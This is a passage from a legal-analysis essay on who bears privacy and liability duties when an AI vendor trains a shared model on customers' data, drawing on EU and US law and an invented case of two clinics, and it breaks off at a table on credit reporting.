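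An order worded like Everalbum's would be a drastic remedy for a shared language model. Read literally, the phrase "in whole or in part" would cover a model that had learned from one shop's wrongly obtained conversations among a million others. Destroying that model would take the service away from every other customer, including any the data had harmed. The RealPage settlement is a more workable precedent because it required the company to retrain its models but not destroy them.

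## When reuse makes the vendor responsible under privacy law

Everalbum had to destroy its face-recognition models because it had obtained people's photos wrongly. A vendor that trains a shared model on the shoe shop's conversations usually has the shop's permission, but the names, addresses and complaints in those conversations are the personal data of shoppers, who may never have heard of the vendor.

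The vendor's duties to those shoppers depend mainly on whose purposes it is serving. If it uses a shopper's message only to carry out the shop's instructions, most of the duties to her stay with the shop. If it also uses the message for its own purposes, it takes on duties to her directly. European law applies this rule through the roles of controller and processor. The United States has no single equivalent, but judges and state legislatures draw a similar line when they decide what counts as wiretapping or as selling data.

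### Controllers and processors

Article 28(3)(a) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows a processor to handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. It remains a processor for everything else.

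Suppose the shoe shop's contract lets the vendor use shoppers' messages only to answer them. If the vendor secretly trains its shared model on the messages, Article 28(10) makes it the controller of that training, with all of a controller's duties.

If the contract permits the training, it is less clear whether the vendor is responsible. The vendor can argue that it is still following the shop's instructions, even if the only instruction was a default setting that the shop never changed.

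The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has rejected a similar argument. In 2024 it consulted on who is responsible for what when one company uses another's generative AI. Some respondents suggested that a vendor could remain a processor while improving its own model with a customer's data, since the customer would benefit too. The ICO replied in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* that a company using data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, even if its clients also benefit. A contract cannot override the facts about who is in control. The UK kept these parts of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the reasoning should carry over to the EU, though it doesn't bind regulators there.

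The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* had already given an example in which one company supplies a shared model called Core, and a customer sends its own data to create a private fine-tune, Core-2. The supplier may be the customer's processor for that work, or a joint controller if the customer has little real say in how the supplier does it. But training later versions of Core on what people type into Core-2 is a different purpose, outside the customer's instructions. The two companies must agree to share the data for that purpose, and the supplier is a separate controller for it. The legal boundary therefore falls in the same place as the technical one, between the private fine-tune and the shared model.

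There is more disagreement about who is responsible when the model is only answering questions. The ICO thinks the vendor and the deployer will often be joint controllers, because the vendor's choice of training data and design largely determines how the model handles a shopper's message. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh similarly argued in 2021 that vendors of AI as a service (ready-made AI that customers use over the internet) were often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing, given how these services then worked.

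Technology companies told the ICO that they were usually processors at this stage, and one said joint control would only create confusion. A trade body feared that the stronger company would push its duties onto the weaker one. This dispute matters less for training a shared model, because the developers who responded accepted that they are controllers when they develop their models. Training the next version on customers' conversations is hard to describe as anything other than development.

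### What the shop still owes its shoppers

The shop keeps its own duties when the vendor becomes a controller, because handing over the messages is itself a use of personal data. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Fashion ID, a German clothing retailer whose website included Facebook's "Like" button. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it. The court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A shop whose chat window feeds customers' messages into a vendor's training set seems to be in a similar position.

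The shop therefore needs a legal basis for passing the messages on. Its contract to deliver the shopper's boots lets it answer her question about the parcel, but doesn't cover training a model, because delivery doesn't require it. To share the messages for training, the shop would have to obtain her consent or show a legitimate interest.

The GDPR also entitles her to know who receives her data, and the shop must tell her about a new purpose before using her data for it. The vendor, as a controller, has to inform her too, but it may have no way to reach her except through the shop's chat window. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, advises companies in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) to work out their roles before any processing starts and to explain the processing in a way people can easily find and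 understand. A line about "service providers" in the shop's privacy policy is very unlikely to do that.

Unless the shopper consents, the new purpose must also be compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive it is and what safeguards apply. In the shoe shop's case, two factors favour compatibility, since training a support chatbot is closely related to answering support questions and removing names lowers the risk. The context weighs against it, because the shopper gave her address to one shop so that it could find her parcel, and the model will serve thousands of other businesses. The EDPB notes that compatibility may be relevant to AI models but leaves national regulators to assess it.

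### The vendor's own legal basis

Few vendors could ask every shopper for consent, so most would rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions.

The vendor needs a lawful, real and precisely stated interest. The EDPB's examples of interests that may qualify include developing a chatbot to assist users, so a support vendor should have little trouble meeting this requirement if it states its interest more specifically than "improving our services".

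Using the data must also be necessary, so a vendor cannot use it if a less intrusive method would work. A model would probably learn just as much about returns from conversations with invented names and addresses, so a vendor that kept the real ones would have to explain why.

The last condition is that the shopper's interests and rights do not outweigh the vendor's. Regulators consider what she could reasonably expect, and a vendor of shared models looks weakest on this point because she has no relationship with it and probably thinks she is dealing only with the shop. The vendor can improve its position with safeguards beyond those the law requires. The EDPB suggests letting people opt out without giving a reason, or waiting between collecting data and training on it so that they have time to exercise their rights. A vendor that retrained every few hours, as Cursor does with Composer, could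 hardly offer such a wait.

Reuse is harder to justify when messages contain sensitive data. A shopper who explains that she needs orthopaedic shoes because of diabetes has revealed health data, which the GDPR forbids companies to use unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. A vendor with a million support conversations will almost certainly have some sensitive data among them.

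If the vendor had no valid legal basis, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the part it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order the vendor to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining the model would be enough.

If the model retains personal data and the bicycle shop uses the model as a controller, the EDPB expects the shop to have checked that the vendor did not develop it unlawfully. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people whose data trained the model. A small shop would probably have to ask where the training data came from and look for any decision by a regulator or court against the vendor.

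### The EU's proposed changes

EU legislation may soon settle part of this. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One new article, 88c, would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, at first opposed the article. Its opposition seemed final in April 2026, when Agence Europe published *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September the idea remained only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law but creates no rules of its own. Technology businesses complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give them enough certainty. On 21 October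 the Council agreed a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88 bis, which it announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Under this version, companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. Training data could contain health and other sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would ease the problem of the shopper with diabetes.

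The privacy campaign group noyb expects the change to go much further in practice. Its *AI* (2026) claims that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, and points out that the safeguards the Council added already apply to any use of personal data. The point about safeguards is fair. The claim about companies' interests goes further than KIberblick's reading, in which the weighing of interests remains, but a shopper would find it harder to object to a use that the law names as legitimate.

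Article 88 bis would strengthen a shared-model vendor's legal basis for training, but it would not obviously change anyone's role. The vendor would still be pursuing its own purposes, and the shop would still need a reason to pass the data on.

Another proposed rule would let a third party that receives pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, treat it as non-personal if the third party could not identify anyone. That might help a company that buys coded conversations for training. It would probably not help the vendor that runs the chat window, since that vendor has the originals, and companies that process data on someone else's behalf would remain under the GDPR in any case. The Commission had also wanted to change the GDPR's definition of personal data, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council left it unchanged.

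As of December 2026, none of this is law, and the text has already reversed direction once. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027. The two can begin negotiating only after that.

### California's wiretap cases

Much of the US litigation over AI vendors and customers' calls relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. The act forbids outsiders to listen in on a private conversation without consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A shop is not an outsider to its own calls, so the outcome often depends on whether its AI vendor counts as part of the shop or as an outsider.

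Courts have used two tests. Under the "extension" test, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor is an extension of the business, like a tape recorder, unless the plaintiff alleges that it used the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the vendor is an outsider if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

| Case | Date | What the vendor handled | Result |
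|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | February 2025 | Customer-service calls to several companies | Claim went ahead under the capability test |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | August 2025 | A phone order to Domino's Pizza | Claim went ahead under the capability test |
| *Popa v. Microsoft* | August 2025 | Browsing on a website | Court dismissed it for lack of concrete harm |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | November 2025 | Calls to a company's support line | Claim went ahead under the capability test |
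| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | January 2026 | Calls to dental clinics | Court dismissed a claim under federal law |

#### Ambriz and Taylor

Google sells software that answers customer-service calls for other companies or listens in and suggests replies to their staff. The plaintiffs in *Ambriz* had called businesses that used it, including a phone company, and said they had never agreed to let Google transcribe or analyse their calls. According to the law firm Goodwin, Google argued in its defence that it supplied only a tool, that it could train its models on the calls only with its business customers' permission, and that the plaintiffs had not shown it had used such permission.

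The judge rejected that defence and chose the capability test. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that one clause of the statute already covers the use of intercepted information, so the judge saw no reason to read a use requirement into the others. The evidence of capability was Google's terms, which allowed the company to use call data for its own purposes if the business client agreed.

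At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that Google trained on anyone's call. But Google's defence was also incomplete, because it relied on permission from the businesses rather than the callers. A shopper who phones the shoe shop may have agreed to nothing, even if the shop's administrator consented to training on the shop's behalf.

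Under the capability test, a vendor that asks permission before training on a call is an outsider, just like one that trains on every call. Under the extension test, the plaintiff has to allege that the vendor actually used the call. Neither test requires anyone to show that the training changed what another customer received.

In *Taylor*, the plaintiff said she thought she was ordering from a Domino's employee when she gave her name, address and card number. An AI system from a company called ConverseNow had taken the call. The judge applied the capability test, but the complaint also cited evidence of actual reuse from ConverseNow's own marketing. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the company's website advertised a "self-learning system" that processed millions of conversations "to improve the guest experience for new and existing partners alike". This supported the claim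 that ConverseNow was using one restaurant's calls to improve its service for others.

WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies either switch off such reuse and forbid it by contract, or tell callers at the start that a third party runs the AI agent, and warns that some courts may require both. The first option is safer under the capability test, because a vendor that has neither the technical ability nor the right to train on calls is much harder to portray as an outsider.

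#### Popa and the question of harm

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. *Popa* concerned Microsoft's Clarity, which records how visitors use a website. The appeals court for the western states, including California, found that the plaintiff had identified nothing embarrassing or private in what Clarity collected. It held that breaking a wiretap statute is not by itself such an injury.

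Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, argues that this ruling and *Ambriz* are incompatible because the ability to misuse data is not yet harm. If higher courts agree, the capability test could become useless in federal court. The conflict is real but may be narrower than the title suggests. A pizza order with a card number is more private than a record of mouse movements, and people have long expected phone calls to be private. Aiello acknowledges that courts could distinguish the cases on such grounds. The standing rule also applies only in federal courts, so plaintiffs could bring similar claims in California state courts.

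Rulings since then have not settled the matter. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the judge in *Valencia*, which came three months after *Popa*, still applied the capability test. The plaintiffs alleged that Invoca could and did use the calls for its own purposes. In *Lisota*, an Illinois judge found that secret listening to calls was enough for standing because it resembled the old common-law wrong of intrusion upon a person's privacy.

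The plaintiff in *Lisota* still lost, at least for now. She had sued only under the federal wiretap law, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. The judge decided that transcribing and analysing calls was essential to the AI phone service that RingCentral, the provider, was selling, and distinguished cases in which companies had used what they overheard to target advertising, a separate business aim. A court might treat training a shared model for other customers either way. A vendor could call it part of running an AI service, but the dental clinic's call would have gone through just as well without it.

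### When sharing counts as a sale

Several US states also regulate the sale of personal data, and some of them don't require money for an exchange to count as a sale. Under California's privacy law, disclosing data to a third party for money or "other valuable consideration" is a sale. Colorado and Connecticut use similar wording, while Virginia's law covers only exchanges for money. If a vendor gives the shoe shop a discount in return for the right to train on its shoppers' messages, the shop may have sold those messages under California law without realizing it.

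A vendor is a service provider if it uses personal data only for the shop's purposes under a suitable contract, and passing data to it is then not a sale. Venable warns that training a shared model on personal data may turn a vendor into a controller under these laws too. The shop might then have to revise its privacy policy, let shoppers opt out of the sale of their data and assess the risks. Some of these laws apply only to businesses above a certain size, so a small shop may be exempt.

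California gives vendors more freedom to reuse personal data than the ICO does. Its regulations allow a service provider to use personal data internally to improve its services. In one example from the regulations, an email-marketing company studies how people respond to one client's messages and offers the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send messages for another client. Using the shoe shop's chats to learn how to phrase a refund message looks like the permitted use. It is less clear that the permission would cover a language model that memorised a shopper's address and could reproduce it for someone else.

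### Quiet changes to terms

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive conduct even where no state privacy law applies. In January 2024, its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their promises about customers' data, including any promise not to train on it. The staff noted that these companies always have a reason to want more data, and that a vendor can infer confidential facts about a business from how it uses the model, such as how fast the business is growing.

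In a second warning, in February, the staff wrote that a company's conduct may be unfair or deceptive if it starts training AI on people's data and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its terms. They had a precedent from 2004, when the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course settled charges that it had rented out customers' details after promising not to, and had then changed its privacy policy to allow it.

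Atlassian gave four months' notice, which would be hard to call quiet. Even with good notice, a vendor is in a weaker position if it applies new terms to data it collected under the old ones, because customers provided that data relying on the earlier promise.

*Khan v. Figma*, a private lawsuit, deals more directly with changed terms than the OkCupid settlement, which barely concerns them. Figma makes design software, and its customers allege that it changed its terms and then enrolled them by default in a setting called "Content Training". Farley and Saladrigas listed the lawsuit in May 2026 among the new cases to watch. The customers' claims rest partly on contract, which could matter to a business whose designs privacy law doesn't protect because they contain no personal data.

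### Wrong answers to other customers

Suppose the vendor complies with all these rules. Every shopper received clear notice, nobody objected and the vendor replaced all the names before training. The model could still learn the shoe shop's thirty-day returns limit and quote it to a bicycle buyer who has sixty days. Her complaint is not about whose data the vendor used, and a returns period is not personal data.

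The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. If a chatbot recorded that a customer had cancelled an order when she hadn't, she could demand a correction. That right covers only facts about her, so it would not help her if the chatbot gave her a bad answer. California's wiretap law would not help her either, because it compensates people for eavesdropping, however good or bad the answers were.

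The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model, even one trained unlawfully, if the vendor can show that the finished model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. Regulators could still penalise the vendor for the training, but the bicycle shop would have no grounds under the GDPR to object to the model's operation and would go on receiving answers from the same weights. The EDPB leaves civil liability to other laws, and a buyer who lost money because of a wrong answer would have to rely on those.

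## Who answers when another customer is harmed

A bicycle buyer who relies on a wrong returns period loses some money. If a shared model wrote instructions for patients, the same kind of error could put someone in hospital. No such case is known, so the example below is invented.

### An invented case: two clinics and one abbreviation

Two clinics, A and B, subscribe to the same AI tool, which turns a doctor's notes into take-home instructions for the patient. At clinic A, "DC" before the name of a medicine means "discharge", so the patient should go home with the medicine and keep taking it. The tool interprets "DC" as "discontinue" and writes instructions to stop the medicine, so clinic A's staff correct them. Both clinics' contracts let the vendor train its shared model on corrections, and the vendor does so.

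At clinic B, "DC" does mean "discontinue". A doctor there prescribes a blood thinner and writes "DC ibuprofen", because taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. The old version of the model would have told the patient to stop taking ibuprofen, but the new version tells her to keep taking it. A nurse is supposed to compare each sheet with the notes, but the tool has been reliable for months, so she only skims this one. The patient follows the instructions, bleeds internally and spends a week in hospital.

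Clinic A's corrections were right for clinic A, and the vendor tested the new version and found it better on average, so nobody acted in bad faith.

The patient can seek compensation from clinic B, which treated her, or from the vendor, whose model wrote the sheet. Clinic B can ask the vendor to reimburse any compensation it pays her and to explain why the tool stopped reading "DC" correctly. The vendor can reply that clinic B should have checked the sheet, and might try to blame clinic A for the data. Clinic A has no loss to claim for and may never learn what happened. Its main complaint would be that nobody told it where its corrections would go.

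### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing was making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm, partly because of the "problem of many hands". In a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, she writes that when many people contribute to a mishap, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". The most visible cause is often far from the important decision. At clinic B, the visible cause is a sheet of paper that a nurse handed over. The important decision, made weeks earlier at the vendor, was to teach a model that serves every clinic what "DC" means at one of them. Perhaps no single person made that decision. An engineer may have approved thousands of corrections without reading the one about "DC".

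*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that online AI services spread responsibility further, because separate organisations keep running parts of the system for one another after it is in use. Clinic A is a supplier as well as a customer, since its corrections go into the model, though its staff probably don't think of the clinic as a supplier.

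Cobbe and colleagues put the accountability horizon, the limit of what each party can see, only one or two steps away. A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with. The patient deals only with clinic B. Clinic B knows the vendor and can guess that the vendor has other customers, but doesn't know that clinic A taught the model a new meaning. As *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out, people in such a system may not know to whom they owe care. Clinic A has never heard of clinic B, so it could hardly look after a patient there.

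Only the vendor deals with both clinics, and even it may not know how either one writes. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both how a model is made and how people use it to assess the risks reliably. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that a risk can come from how different parties' contributions interact, and may not appear until someone uses the system. Here, each clinic's staff understood their own abbreviation, but the model created a danger by learning from one clinic and writing for the other.

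Cobbe and colleagues suggest ways to extend the horizon, such as tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring providers to find out what their customers use a service for. They expect these measures to help only partly. In the clinic case, it might have been enough for the vendor to ask each clinic for its list of abbreviations.

They also think the lack of accountability is partly deliberate. Providers write contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use it.

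### Liability caps and indemnities

Clinic A and clinic B each have a contract with the vendor, but not with each other. Clinic B's only contract claim is therefore against the vendor, and their contract usually limits that claim in several ways.

A liability cap sets the most the vendor has to pay. National Law Review describes caps based on the amounts payable under the contract, sometimes with a multiplier. Suppose clinic B pays the vendor $12,000 a year, the cap is one year's fees, and the clinic settles with the patient for $400,000. The clinic can recover at most $12,000 from the vendor, or 3% of the settlement.

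An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. Vendors' indemnities are often narrow, and IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that customers may have to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from their own use of the AI. If clinic B has signed such a clause and the patient wins $400,000 from the vendor, clinic B could have to reimburse the vendor. Courts do not always enforce these clauses, especially when a company uses one to pass on the cost of its own negligence, but a small clinic would have to pay for a lawsuit to challenge one.

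A contract may also make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Clinic B's nurse skimmed the sheet, so the vendor could argue that the clinic broke the contract.

One set of survey figures turns up repeatedly in discussions of these clauses:

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
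| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to follow all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Covers other people's intellectual-property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Lets the vendor use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* attributes the figures to a Stanford analysis. They come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for Stanford's legal-technology centre that uses data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Mack compares "a sampling" of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software contracts, but does not say how many contracts there were or how they were chosen.

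The missing number matters for the smaller gaps. If each group had 100 contracts, the seven-point difference in vendor caps could easily be chance, but the 25-point difference in documentation warranties almost certainly would not be. The figures may also describe opening offers more than final deals. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) used an earlier set of TermScout data, with 880 vendors' standard forms and 289 negotiated agreements, and treated only the negotiated ones as the measure of the market. A hospital chain can probably get better terms than the table suggests, while a small clinic will usually sign the standard form. The 92% in the last row covers many uses of data, so it does not mean that 92% of vendors train shared models on it.

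TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* also describes the typical vendor as disclaiming nearly all warranties and limiting its liability to subscription fees. It recommends that vendors define what counts as a material change to a model, notify customers of such changes and let them respond before release. These steps would have helped clinic B more than most of the protections lawyers recommend when a vendor trains on customer data. The list in Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models*, for example, mainly protects a customer's data from misuse. Clinic B could follow nearly all of that list, even forbidding training on its own data, and still receive a model that had learned the wrong meaning from clinic A.

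None of these clauses binds the patient, who signed no contract with the vendor. Her claims depend on the general law.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for a "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses one in its work. Here, the vendor is the provider and both clinics are deployers. These roles are separate from the controller and processor roles in privacy law.

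Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The clinics' tool would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that an outside body must assess, or as a safety component of such a device. A vendor might describe the tool as a clerical aid to avoid that classification. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, software used only for assistance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. The health exception would help the patient if the tool were part of a medical device. If the tool had no connection to a medical device, it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

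Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the act calls a feedback loop, and must take measures against such loops. This rule suits a model that trains on its own answers, like the one that spread goblins, better than it suits the clinics, where the new meaning came from people. A vendor that retrains every month could also argue that it releases a series of finished versions, none of which "continues to learn". Article 10, on training data, suits the clinics' case better because it requires data to take account of the particular setting in which people will use the system. A vendor that trained on one clinic's abbreviations for use in all clinics would have trouble showing that it had met that requirement.

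Clinic B must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The nurse's quick look may not be enough oversight. Clinic A has the same duties, but they concern its own use of the tool and do not require it to consider how its corrections will affect patients elsewhere.

A deployer becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Clinic A's corrections would not make it a provider, because the vendor decided to train on them and released the result. Clinic B would be more likely to count as a provider if it had used a general-purpose chatbot to write medication instructions.

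While the act was still a draft, Cobbe and colleagues argued that this rule would give a customer duties about training and testing that it could never fulfil, while exempting the company that built the model. The July amendment partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to give the new one technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms.

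Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers. Some of the clinics' data therefore goes back to the vendor for monitoring, but the article does not authorise the vendor to train on it. Good monitoring might have prevented the injury. Clinic A's corrections were evidence that "DC" had more than one meaning, and a vendor that studied them before training could have found the conflict.

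These duties will arrive late because the high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The firm notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a later chapter. Article 72 still probably has little effect before those dates, because it applies only to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans. The dates for medical tools could change again, because the Commission has proposed amending the part of the act that lists medical-device law.

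Even when the rules apply, the patient needs a different law to claim compensation. The rules let her complain to a regulator, which can fine the vendor.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is the patient's best basis for a claim against the vendor. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed this date from 9 December.

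The clinics' tool may have been on the market for years before that. But the directive's introduction treats a product as new if a software update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies it. Courts will have to decide whether one retraining run is a substantial modification.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider several factors in deciding this, including the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. The patient therefore only has to show that the tool reversed a doctor's instruction and that she was injured as a result. She doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. She also doesn't have to trace the error to clinic A, which might be impossible given the limits of attribution.

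Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by updates within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers and decides when to change the weights is clearly in control. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that failing to supply security updates can also create liability.

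Proof should also become easier. If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of what changed between versions. According to Reed Smith, the court can require this evidence in an understandable form, so the vendor may have to compile an explanation instead of just handing over log files. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, so a breach of the AI Act could eventually help the patient. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

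Its best defence may be that the product worked and the patient followed bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice did not make the printed paper a defective product, and the new directive does not count information as a product either. But the clinics' tool wrote the incorrect instruction itself, from a correct note, which looks much more like a malfunction.

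The vendor could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. This would be hard to maintain about an abbreviation with two well-known meanings, and Finland does not allow the defence.

If the vendor built its tool on another company's faulty model, the patient could claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the bill. The vendor must pay in full even if the nurse's mistake contributed to the harm, though it may then try to recover a share from clinic B. It cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. The vendor might claim that clinic A supplied a faulty "component", a term that includes intangible items. But clinic A never sold the vendor anything, and a correction looks like information rather than a component.

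The directive helps clinic B much less, because it compensates only individuals. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. Clinic B could itself be liable under the same rule if it sold the tool to other clinics under its own name.

The patient's rights will also depend on where she lives. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith, and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany has since caught up, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that its new rules cover apps and AI from 9 December. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. If the patient's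 country is late, she generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows, and she may have a claim against the state.

To claim against clinic A or clinic B, she would have to rely on national law on negligence or contract. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability rules back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for an injured patient, because the act contains no right to compensation.

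### Negligence, products and agents in the United States

An American patient would probably sue clinic B first, for negligence. She would have to show that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful clinic would do, and that this caused her injury. The duty is clear. A nurse who compared the sheet with the notes would have seen the contradiction, so the clinic would find it hard to defend itself, whatever the vendor did.

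The patient could also sue the vendor for negligence, even without a contract. American courts have accepted since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916 that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people who never bought anything from it directly. She would argue that a careful vendor would have tested for ambiguous abbreviations, a familiar hazard in medicine, and the vendor would respond that it warned clinics to check every sheet. Courts in many states would let clinic B recover its own financial losses only under its contract, where the cap applies.

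A claim against clinic A would be very weak, because the clinic corrected its own records accurately and could hardly have foreseen an injury at a clinic it did not know existed.

Product liability would let the patient avoid proving carelessness, but American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI app to proceed, but not claims about the ideas expressed in the chatbot's conversations. The patient would therefore do better to challenge how the vendor built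 and updated the tool than the sentence it wrote.

#### Mobley v. Workday

A vendor may argue that it only supplies a tool and that its customers make the decisions. An employment case has tested that argument. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one turned him down, often within minutes. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

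In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She rejected the claim that it was an "employment agency", as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) describes. In June 2026 she went further under California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that any liability Workday has is for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has found that the software discriminated.

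An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but an employer cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's software. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) responds that employers still have a right of control, because they can switch off features, override results or cancel the contract, and that this right is enough even if they never use it. Chang would distinguish vendors that take part in a decision, for instance by scoring applicants, from those that only supply a tool, such as a database.

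By that test, a model that writes a patient's instructions looks more like a participant than a database does. But the comparison with *Mobley* is weakened because a nurse checks the model's work, while the *Mobley* plaintiffs allege that the software decided without meaningful human oversight. The judge emphasised that allegation, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. The case also rests on employment statutes that expressly mention agents, and no similar statute covers the clinics' tool. The patient may not need one, since a company that acts on another's behalf is ordinarily liable for its own negligence. *Mobley* is more useful to her as a sign that judges will consider what a vendor's software does as well as what the vendor calls itself.

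### How credit reporting divides the duties

American law has dealt for decades with another system in which many businesses supply data to a pool and other businesses rely on it. Banks and other lenders report how people repay their debts, credit bureaus combine the reports, and other lenders use them to make decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives each party its own duties:

| Role in credit reporting | Main duties | Closest role in the clinic case |
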